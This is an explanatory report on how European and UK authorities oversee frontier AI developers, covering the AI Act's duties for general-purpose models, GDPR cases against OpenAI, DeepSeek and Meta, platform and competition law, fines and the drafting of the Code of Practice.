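# How European regulators oversee frontier AI developers, and what they dispute

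## Who oversees frontier AI developers in Europe, and under which laws

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, DeepSeek is Chinese, and Mistral, in Paris, is the only European firm usually counted among them. All of them have users in Europe, which gives European authorities a say in what they do. Since 2023, those authorities have forced a chatbot offline, demanded documents about how companies train and test their models, and negotiated for months over permission to examine a model.

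The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. The other relevant EU laws, which cover personal data, online platforms and competition, predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as does national criminal law. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has its own rules and regulators. Most disputes concern what a developer must do to make a model safe and lawful, what it must show a regulator, and on what terms it may sell in Europe.

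### Why one company faces several authorities

Each law covers a different activity, so a firm that trains a model, runs a chatbot on it and builds the chatbot into its own social network answers to several regulators. Training on text from the web involves processing the names, opinions and sometimes medical details of millions of people, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, and national data protection authorities enforce it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the model under the AI Act. The social network falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Commission enforces against the largest platforms and national coordinators enforce against the others. Competition authorities can step in if the firm shuts rival chatbots out of a service it dominates, and prosecutors can do so if the chatbot produces sexual images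 of children. If the firm also sells in the UK, British regulators can examine much of the same conduct again under British law.

A developer that satisfies one authority can still face action from another. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and is known as the AI omnibus, leaves the GDPR unchanged apart from narrow exceptions, so having AI Act paperwork in order is no defence to a data protection complaint. Authorities also don't have to wait for the AI Act. In January 2026, seven months before the AI Office could enforce anything, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the case as an example of older digital law being applied to generative AI.

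The AI Act assigns supervision differently for models and systems. A model is the trained network, such as GPT-5, and a system is the product built around it, such as ChatGPT. Only the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also supervises systems when the same company made both the system and the model, or when the system is part of one of the largest platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise all other systems, except those used by the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees. For example, if a Spanish retailer builds a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model, Spanish authorities supervise the retailer's assistant and the AI Office supervises OpenAI's model.

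National authorities still oversee some systems even when one company made both the model and the system, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for police and courts. The AI Office controls the others, and national authorities can only ask it to act. Under the omnibus, a national authority that suspects a breach in one of those systems can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

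### What the AI Act asks of every provider

The Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is headquartered. A non-EU provider must normally appoint a representative in the EU. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes offering the model through downloads, cloud services or a programming interface, and using it internally where that use is essential to a service for others.

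The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly a model of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) trained on a large dataset, which is small by current standards. The test is only indicative, and the guidelines that contain it are not binding, because the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and very little fine-tuning comes close to that.

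*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets four duties for every provider:

- Keep technical documentation on the model, its training, its testing and the results, and hand it to the AI Office on request.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders keep their works out of data mining.
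- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the summary has to be public. The technical file, which covers matters such as architecture, computing resources and energy use, goes to officials under confidentiality rules. Outsiders can therefore learn in general terms what data a company used to train its model, but very little about how it tested the model.

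Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), the architecture and information on use. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, which matters because some of the largest models are open. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) says was billed as the largest open-weight model in the world. Enforcement against such a release is difficult because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

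### The added duties for models with systemic risk

In the Act, "systemic risk" means the danger that a very capable model causes large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which a model acts outside human direction.

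*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Finally, they must protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack, since a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

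The Act does not specify how good an evaluation has to be, or how much risk may remain after mitigation. A company can either follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that most of the large developers have signed, or persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The AI Act is unclear about whether the AI Office can oversee unreleased models. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use, which suggests that the Office may ask about an accident inside a laboratory. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so unreleased models may fall outside the Office's authority. No court has decided which reading is correct.

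### What the 10^25 threshold measures

The added duties apply to models in the systemic-risk class. As a first test, *Article 51*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

A floating-point operation is a single sum, such as the addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training consists of an enormous quantity of these sums, and 10^25 is a one with 25 zeros after it. A common rule of thumb in the field puts the total at

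operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes out at 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the line. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at about 40% of their rated speed, would need roughly a month for it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), relying on the research group Epoch AI, put the cost at the time at tens of millions of euros.

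The threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only loosely linked to what the model can do, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. It is useful because a company knows that amount early, often before training has finished, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities until somebody tests it. Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission also has to change the threshold when technical progress makes it obsolete.

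A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that the model is not dangerous. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can make its case in the same notification. If the Commission rejects the argument, the added duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end only on the day the provider is told.

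### The timetable, and the office that enforces it

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The dates depend on the model, not the company, so a single developer may have an old model with a year of grace left and a new one that the AI Office can already investigate. Lawyers at the American firm WSGR advise clients to work out the date for each model and record their reasoning. In practice, the grace period covers less and less because frontier developers replace their main models within months. The AI omnibus did not change any of these three dates, though it postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

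During the year without enforcement, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explained their methods and officials asked questions. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission still describes these talks as the "first tool of choice". The Commission can now back these talks with powers to demand information, test a model, require safety measures and impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

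The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. It sits within the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, and works under that department's annual plan. National data protection authorities, by contrast, have a legal guarantee of independence from their governments. Because the Commission both makes decisions about OpenAI or Google under the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States, a company with a grievance can take it to the Commission's political leaders.

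The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported in June 2026 that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. A few weeks later, The Next Web reported that the unit, which evaluates frontier models, had 36 people. These figures differ slightly, perhaps because the sources define staff differently, but both are close to 40. Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, counted 71 people in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Five members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, had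 also written to the Commission in May, worried that the office had too few staff.

### Data protection, and why so many cases go to Ireland

The GDPR has applied since 2018 to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Every member state has at least one authority to enforce it. These authorities can fine companies and order them to stop processing personal data, which may force a chatbot to shut down in that country.

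The GDPR's lead-authority rule, often called the one-stop shop, prevents national data protection authorities from bringing more than two dozen parallel cases against a company over the same conduct. A company that operates across borders deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its "main establishment", normally the place of its central administration in the EU. Google, Meta, X, OpenAI and Anthropic all run their European business through Irish companies, so their lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Mistral's is the French authority, the CNIL.

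The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, and the Board's decision binds the lead authority. Another authority can also take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months when it believes people there need immediate protection.

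Under this rule, a company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it directly. Several of the AI cases began this way. OpenAI was in this position from the launch of ChatGPT until February 2024, when its Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data. DeepSeek was in the same position when its chatbot became popular in Europe in early 2025. Appointing a legal representative in the EU does not give a company a lead authority. Opening an Irish subsidiary that really makes the decisions about data does, and this reduces the number of regulators the company has to deal with.

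Christoph contrasts the AI Act, under which the Commission fines model providers, with the GDPR, where fragmentation has slowed enforcement and some national authorities have been criticized for thin resources and inconsistent decisions. He is right that a single enforcer avoids conflicting decisions between countries, but a slow or timid Commission would weaken enforcement in all 27, and the AI Act doesn't let a national authority in Rome or Hamburg act first against a general-purpose model.

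### Platforms, competition and crime

The DSA covers services that carry or find other people's content. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess the systemic risks of their service each year, reduce them and pay for an outside audit. The Commission supervises these duties. Smaller services answer to a national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where they are established, which is again often Ireland.

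A chatbot can fall under the DSA if a company builds it into a very large platform, as X did with Grok, or if so many people use it to search the web that it becomes a very large search engine itself, a question that arose over ChatGPT. The AI Act applies in both cases too. Under the omnibus, the DSA's risk assessment and audit come first, and the AI Office may investigate afterwards. According to the omnibus's recitals, officials may use information from one procedure in the other only if the company agrees, which is generous to the company given that the Commission runs both.

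EU competition law addresses market power rather than model safety. It forbids a company from abusing a dominant position, for instance by closing a popular messaging service to rival chatbots. The Commission and national competition authorities can both enforce this ban, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Both can also order interim measures before a case is finished, which lets them act faster than most of the other regulators covered here.

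Criminal law is a matter for the member states. Their prosecutors can search offices and summon executives, and they answer to national courts rather than to the Commission. The omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Prosecutors can still bring charges for the same conduct, subject to the principle that nobody should be punished twice for one offence.

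The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its data protection regulator, the ICO, applies a British version of the GDPR and does not defer to a lead authority abroad. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023. Lawmakers wrote the act for search engines and services where users share content, so it originally covered chatbots only partly. The Competition and Markets Authority handles competition. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to compel them.

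### How large the fines can be

The table gives the ceilings for the laws that come up most often. Percentages are of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or, for the UK law, of a similar measure called "qualifying worldwide revenue".

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
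| AI Act: prohibited practices | AI Office or national authorities, depending on the system | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| GDPR | National data protection authorities | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher |
| DSA | Commission for the largest services, national coordinators for others | 6% |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | 10% or £18 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. For a young company, the fixed sum of €15 million may matter more, because it exceeds 3% of turnover for any firm with less than €500 million in sales. Fines depend on how serious the breach is and how long it lasts, and most are far below the maximum.

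*Article 101* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the same 3% ceiling on fines whether a provider breaks a substantive rule, gives the Commission misleading information or refuses access to its model. On paper, a frontier developer therefore can't lower its maximum fine by withholding information about a breach. The DSA, by contrast, caps the fine for misleading answers at 1%.

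Besides fining companies, regulators can restrict their products or take them off the market. The AI Office can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. A data protection authority can forbid the processing on which a chatbot depends, and Ofcom can ask a court to have a service blocked. For a company with hundreds of millions of European users, a few months off the market could easily cost more than a fine.

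## Data protection: ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy, Meta AI in Ireland

When ChatGPT spread through Europe in early 2023, the AI Act was still a draft, but the GDPR had applied for almost five years. Data protection authorities were therefore the first to act against AI developers. They took ChatGPT offline in Italy for a month, ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, and delayed Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts for almost a year. A court annulled the only fine they imposed over ChatGPT's launch. Most of these disputes are about whether a company may train a model on people's personal data without asking them.

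### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, prompted by the leak, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and, above all, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its algorithms. The Garante also found that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

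The Garante's president issued the order alone, under an urgency procedure, and the full authority ratified it on 8 April, as Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records. The order formally covered only data processing, but a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, told the Garante it was willing to cooperate.

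On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by 30 April. By the time ChatGPT returned on 28 April, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training, and added an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary on the Italian case. The Garante secured these changes to a widely used product in four weeks without a fine. They did not affect the model, which OpenAI had already trained on the disputed data.

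### The €15 million fine, and why a court annulled it

The investigation went on for another year and a half. On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million, the first fine under the GDPR over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis, given people too little information, failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 leak, and had no age verification at launch. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out an information campaign the regulator ordered in April 2023, and ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites.

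OpenAI called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly twenty times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary gives this objection some support, since the Garante had fined Clearview AI, a company that built a mass facial-recognition database, only €20 million. But it also describes the Garante's findings against OpenAI as hard to contest.

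OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and the Court of Rome needed only one of them to annul the whole decision on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which the court published in May. The dates decided the case:

- On 26 January 2024 the Garante formally notified OpenAI of the alleged violations. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU, so the Garante was entitled to act.
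- On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its European establishment and became the lead authority.
- On 2 November 2024 the Garante adopted its decision.

The court held that a case must move to the new lead authority if the company acquires a main establishment at any time before the final decision. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Garante had therefore lost the power to decide by November.

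The Garante had argued that the transfer rule covered only continuing violations, and that those from ChatGPT's launch were already over. The EDPB's task force on ChatGPT had given this view some support, writing in May 2024 that pending cases should go to the lead authority where the infringement was continuing. The court replied that the Garante's reading would force judges to examine the merits of a case to find out who was allowed to hear it. A single cut-off date is easier to apply, but it also lets a company under investigation change its regulator by opening an office. OpenAI had registered its Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak and before the Garante's first order, and the court made no finding about why.

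So nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law when it launched ChatGPT. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened inquiries, but none had published a final decision by March 2026. According to the court, other authorities had passed their files to the Irish authority. The Irish authority can now pursue the matter, but it has a reputation for slowness. PPC Land cites a May 2018 complaint about Meta on which an EU court had to order further action in January 2025. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not yet seen the court's reasons and could not say whether it would appeal.

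### DeepSeek and companies with no office in Europe

Italy acted faster against DeepSeek, whose chatbot reached the top of the app-store charts in January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante called their reply completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, which describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

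DeepSeek's answer was poor, because the GDPR can still apply to a company with no European office. Such a company has no lead authority, so every national authority can act against it. According to PPC Land, authorities in 30 countries could do so at the same time, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, where the GDPR also applies.

An authority has little power over a company with no local staff to summon or money to seize. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, therefore tried to reach DeepSeek through the app stores. In May 2025 she asked the company to remove its app from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers, which require protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. DeepSeek did not comply. In June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under a DSA procedure. A platform that receives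 such a report must examine it and decide promptly, but it does not have to agree, so the decision on whether DeepSeek stayed in the German stores fell to two American companies, one of which sells a competing chatbot.

Both authorities acted against DeepSeek's app and online service. Their measures had little effect on its models, which anyone can download. A German company that runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers sends no data to China.

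### Meta's pause in Ireland

Meta, unlike DeepSeek, had a lead authority, the Irish Data Protection Commission. In spring 2024 the company told European users that from 26 June it would train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The privacy group noyb, founded in Vienna by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries. On 14 June, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta agreed to wait. There was no order and no fine. (The authority was less patient with X, which it took to the Irish High Court that August over the training of Grok.)

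Meta also postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, saying that without local data Europeans would get a "second-rate experience". In March 2025 it launched a text-only version, more limited than the American product, and said it had not trained the underlying model on European users' data. It did not begin training on Europeans' posts until 27 May.

When training began, Meta had accepted several safeguards:

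- It sent users clearer notices, well in advance.
- It made its objection form easier to find and use, and undertook to honour every objection.
- It removed identifying details from the training data and filtered what the model could produce.
- It left out private messages and the accounts of under-18s.
- It had to report to the Irish authority in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary seems too generous in concluding that these conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's first proposal. The safeguards were better, but Meta still used adults' public posts on the same legal basis and included users who did nothing.

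### Who was responsible for the late launches

Google had a similar experience a year before Meta. It planned to release its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in the EU in June 2023. The Irish authority said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Google launched Bard a month later and gave users more information and more control over their data.

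The companies blame unclear law and disagreement among regulators. Meta called the 2024 pause a step backwards for European innovation and said it had been consulting the Irish authority since March. A month after the pause, it announced that it would withhold its next models, which could handle both images and text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Regulators say that companies already knew about the GDPR and chose their own launch dates, and that some presented finished products without the required documentation.

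The regulators are right about Bard and ChatGPT. A privacy notice and an impact assessment are ordinary duties, and Google and OpenAI could have dealt with them before launch. Meta had a better case because there was no agreed answer for it to look up. When the Irish authority asked the EDPB for guidance in September 2024, it acknowledged that the national authorities had no common position on training with personal data.

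### Whether "legitimate interest" permits training

The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Consent is the best known, but a company that copies millions of web pages cannot ask everyone who appears in them. Developers therefore rely on "legitimate interest" under Article 6(1)(f), which lets them use the data without consent if their reason is good enough and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

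In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December in reply to the Irish request, the Board accepted that this basis can cover both training a model and running it. The company must pass three tests, and it must do so before it starts:

1. **A legitimate interest.** The interest has to be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. The Board gives the development of a conversational assistant as an example, so most developers will pass.
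2. **Necessity.** The training must serve that interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. If a model trained without personal data would do the job, the company may not use personal data. The amount of data also has to be proportionate.
3. **Balance.** The company's interest must not be outweighed by those of the people in the data. Authorities look at how private the data is, how many people it concerns, whether they include children, and whether people could reasonably expect this use.

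The third test is the hardest for a company that collects its data by web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Someone who posted on a forum in 2009 could hardly have expected the post to help train a chatbot. According to the EDPB, indiscriminate scraping may also make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. A company can improve its position by doing more than the law requires. It can skip websites that object to scraping, leave out sources likely to expose vulnerable people, or let anyone opt out before collection begins, without having to give a reason. The ordinary right to object is narrower, because people have to cite their particular situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

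The Board left national authorities to judge particular models "case by case", a phrase that recurs throughout the opinion. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, by Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird, said that organisations welcomed the explicit confirmation of legitimate interest but had hoped for practical solutions, and were now "partway there".

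The opinion also leaves out Article 9 of the GDPR, which may be the most awkward problem for developers. Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. The Board cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case involving Meta, on data that a company collects in bulk and cannot separate. Under that ruling, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies. Any large collection of web text contains such items, so on a strict reading of the ruling, it is difficult to see how anyone could lawfully train a large language model on the open web.

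### The test in practice: Meta before the Cologne court

A German court applied the three tests to Meta in May 2025. The consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training before it started, and on 23 May the court refused. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that training needs large amounts of data which nobody can reliably anonymise in full, and that no milder method would be equally effective. In balancing the interests, it gave weight to Meta's safeguards. Meta would use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find, without identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. The court also interpreted the prohibition on processing sensitive data more narrowly than the strict reading does, partly because Meta was not looking for such data.

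The court made only a summary examination in urgent proceedings, and its ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. The ruling still helped Meta a good deal, as did the fact that the court broadly agreed with the Irish authority. A few days later, Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped his own urgent procedure against Meta in favour of a common European approach.

Noyb had sent Meta a formal warning on 14 May and threatened a collective lawsuit. It argued that Meta should ask for consent, and that an interest in making money from AI does not override the rights of people who joined a social network years earlier. It pointed out that in 2023 the Court of Justice had refused to accept legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's personalised advertising, which is arguably less intrusive than AI training. Its other main objection was that once Meta has trained a model on someone's data, and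 especially once it has published the weights, it may be unable to correct or delete that data, as the GDPR entitles people to demand. An objection form is therefore most useful to people who fill it in before training begins.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Noyb's practical objection depends on the data still being in the model after training. Hamburg's commissioner had argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because it holds fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. He concluded that people can exercise their rights only over the chatbot's inputs and outputs. If he was right, the GDPR would apply to the training and to the chatbot, but not to the model file.

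The EDPB did not accept this as a general rule. Information from the training text can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, it reasoned, even if no record of it exists there in readable form, and researchers have managed to extract training data from some models. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
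- that somebody could obtain such data, on purpose or by accident, by asking the model questions.

The likelihood has to be "insignificant" for every person in the data, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model may fail this standard if it correctly repeats even one well-known person's birthday from its training text.

The developer has to supply the proof. Authorities should look at how it selected and cleaned the data, how it trained the model, and the results of simulated attacks. These attacks include membership inference, which tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, and attempts to make the model repeat its training text word for word. If the authority finds the documents unconvincing, it can find the company in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance, whether or not anyone has extracted data.

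The Board expects less testing to show that a model is anonymous if only a company's own employees can use it than if it is open to everybody. Output filters, which block certain answers, reduce the risk that questions will draw out personal data, but they don't stop someone who has the weights. Developers that release their weights, such as Meta and DeepSeek, will therefore find it harder to show that a model is anonymous than developers that don't.

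### What follows if the training was unlawful

An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to delete the data it should not have used. If the company cannot separate that data from the rest, the authority may order it to erase the entire dataset or the model itself. Any such order must be proportionate, and the authority must consider milder remedies such as retraining. A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of euros to train, so deletion would be a far heavier penalty than the fine OpenAI received. The Garante did not order deletion, even though it had concluded that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for the training.

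The EDPB distinguishes three situations after a model has been trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the original breach can also make the later use unlawful, depending on the circumstances. If another company takes over such a model, for example to build a customer-service assistant, it must make its own reasonable check of how the developer obtained the data. It can hardly claim not to have known of a breach that an authority or court has already found. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, so the earlier breach does not affect whether that operation is lawful.

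The rule on anonymous models is attractive to developers, perhaps too attractive, because a company could train unlawfully, anonymise the model, accept a fine for the training and keep the product. The Board tries to limit this by refusing to accept a mere assertion of anonymity and by leaving authorities free to take corrective measures over the training. National law may also be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for instance, prohibits the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

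### The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the matter by legislation, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The package's amendments to the AI Act have applied since July 2026, but its data protection changes are still under negotiation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on them on 21 October 2026.

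The Council's text would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, stating that a company may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when it develops or operates an AI model or system (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The balancing test would remain, because it is part of legitimate interest. The text would also create a narrow exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set incidentally, which would remove most of the difficulty with Article 9. A company could not collect such data on purpose and would have to delete any it found. Where deletion is technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

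The Council rejected another Commission proposal, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had opposed it in a joint opinion in February 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Part of the proposal survives in a new rule on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces names and other identifiers. The data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot work out whom it describes. A developer that buys such a dataset could then train on it without the GDPR applying, unless it was processing the data on somebody else's behalf.

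Noyb considers all this a disaster. noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the text as making any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including the use of old chats and of data about people who were never an AI company's customers. Schrems called it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". These claims go further than Cornelißen's account, in which companies still have to weigh people's interests against their own. But that balancing test may not restrain companies much once the legislature has declared AI training a legitimate interest in principle, and noyb reasonably fears that regulators will treat the result as settled. Noyb is less convincing when it says that the text adds no real safeguards, because according to Cornelißen the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, whereas today it applies only to processing on some legal bases.

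Noyb writes that Germany supported the text, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, gives a more specific account in which Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. The German objections he describes concern cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote is weak evidence of the German government's view of AI training.

The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its political camps still disagreed widely in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026), and Rudl expects a common position in February 2027. Only then can the Parliament and the Council negotiate a final text. Until that text takes effect, developers have to pass the existing three tests, with the Board's opinion as their main guide.

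## The Code of Practice: who signed, who refused and why

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that his company might leave Europe. He said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, 2023). He objected to a draft that might have classed large models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which carried heavier duties. The next day Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). A day later Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023).

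OpenAI still got much of what it had lobbied for. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses Commission records to show that the company had argued since 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 put large models in a separate category with fewer duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI contributed. Altman's threat probably had little effect, because members of Parliament had agreed on their draft earlier in May 2023, before he made it.

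That category grew into the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter describes duties so briefly that companies needed more detailed guidance, and from late 2024 negotiations moved to the Code of Practice.

### How the Code came about

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, nine of them for the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). They could comment on the first draft, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, until 28 November 2024, and on the second until 15 January 2025.

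The Code changed most between the second draft and the third. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) refined a set of key performance indicators, measurable targets for checking whether a company keeps its commitments. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, dropped them and instead tightened the reporting commitments and introduced a standard form for documenting a model. It had two commitments for all providers and another 16 for providers of models with systemic risk. The final version still has two for all providers, but the number for providers of models with systemic risk fell to ten.

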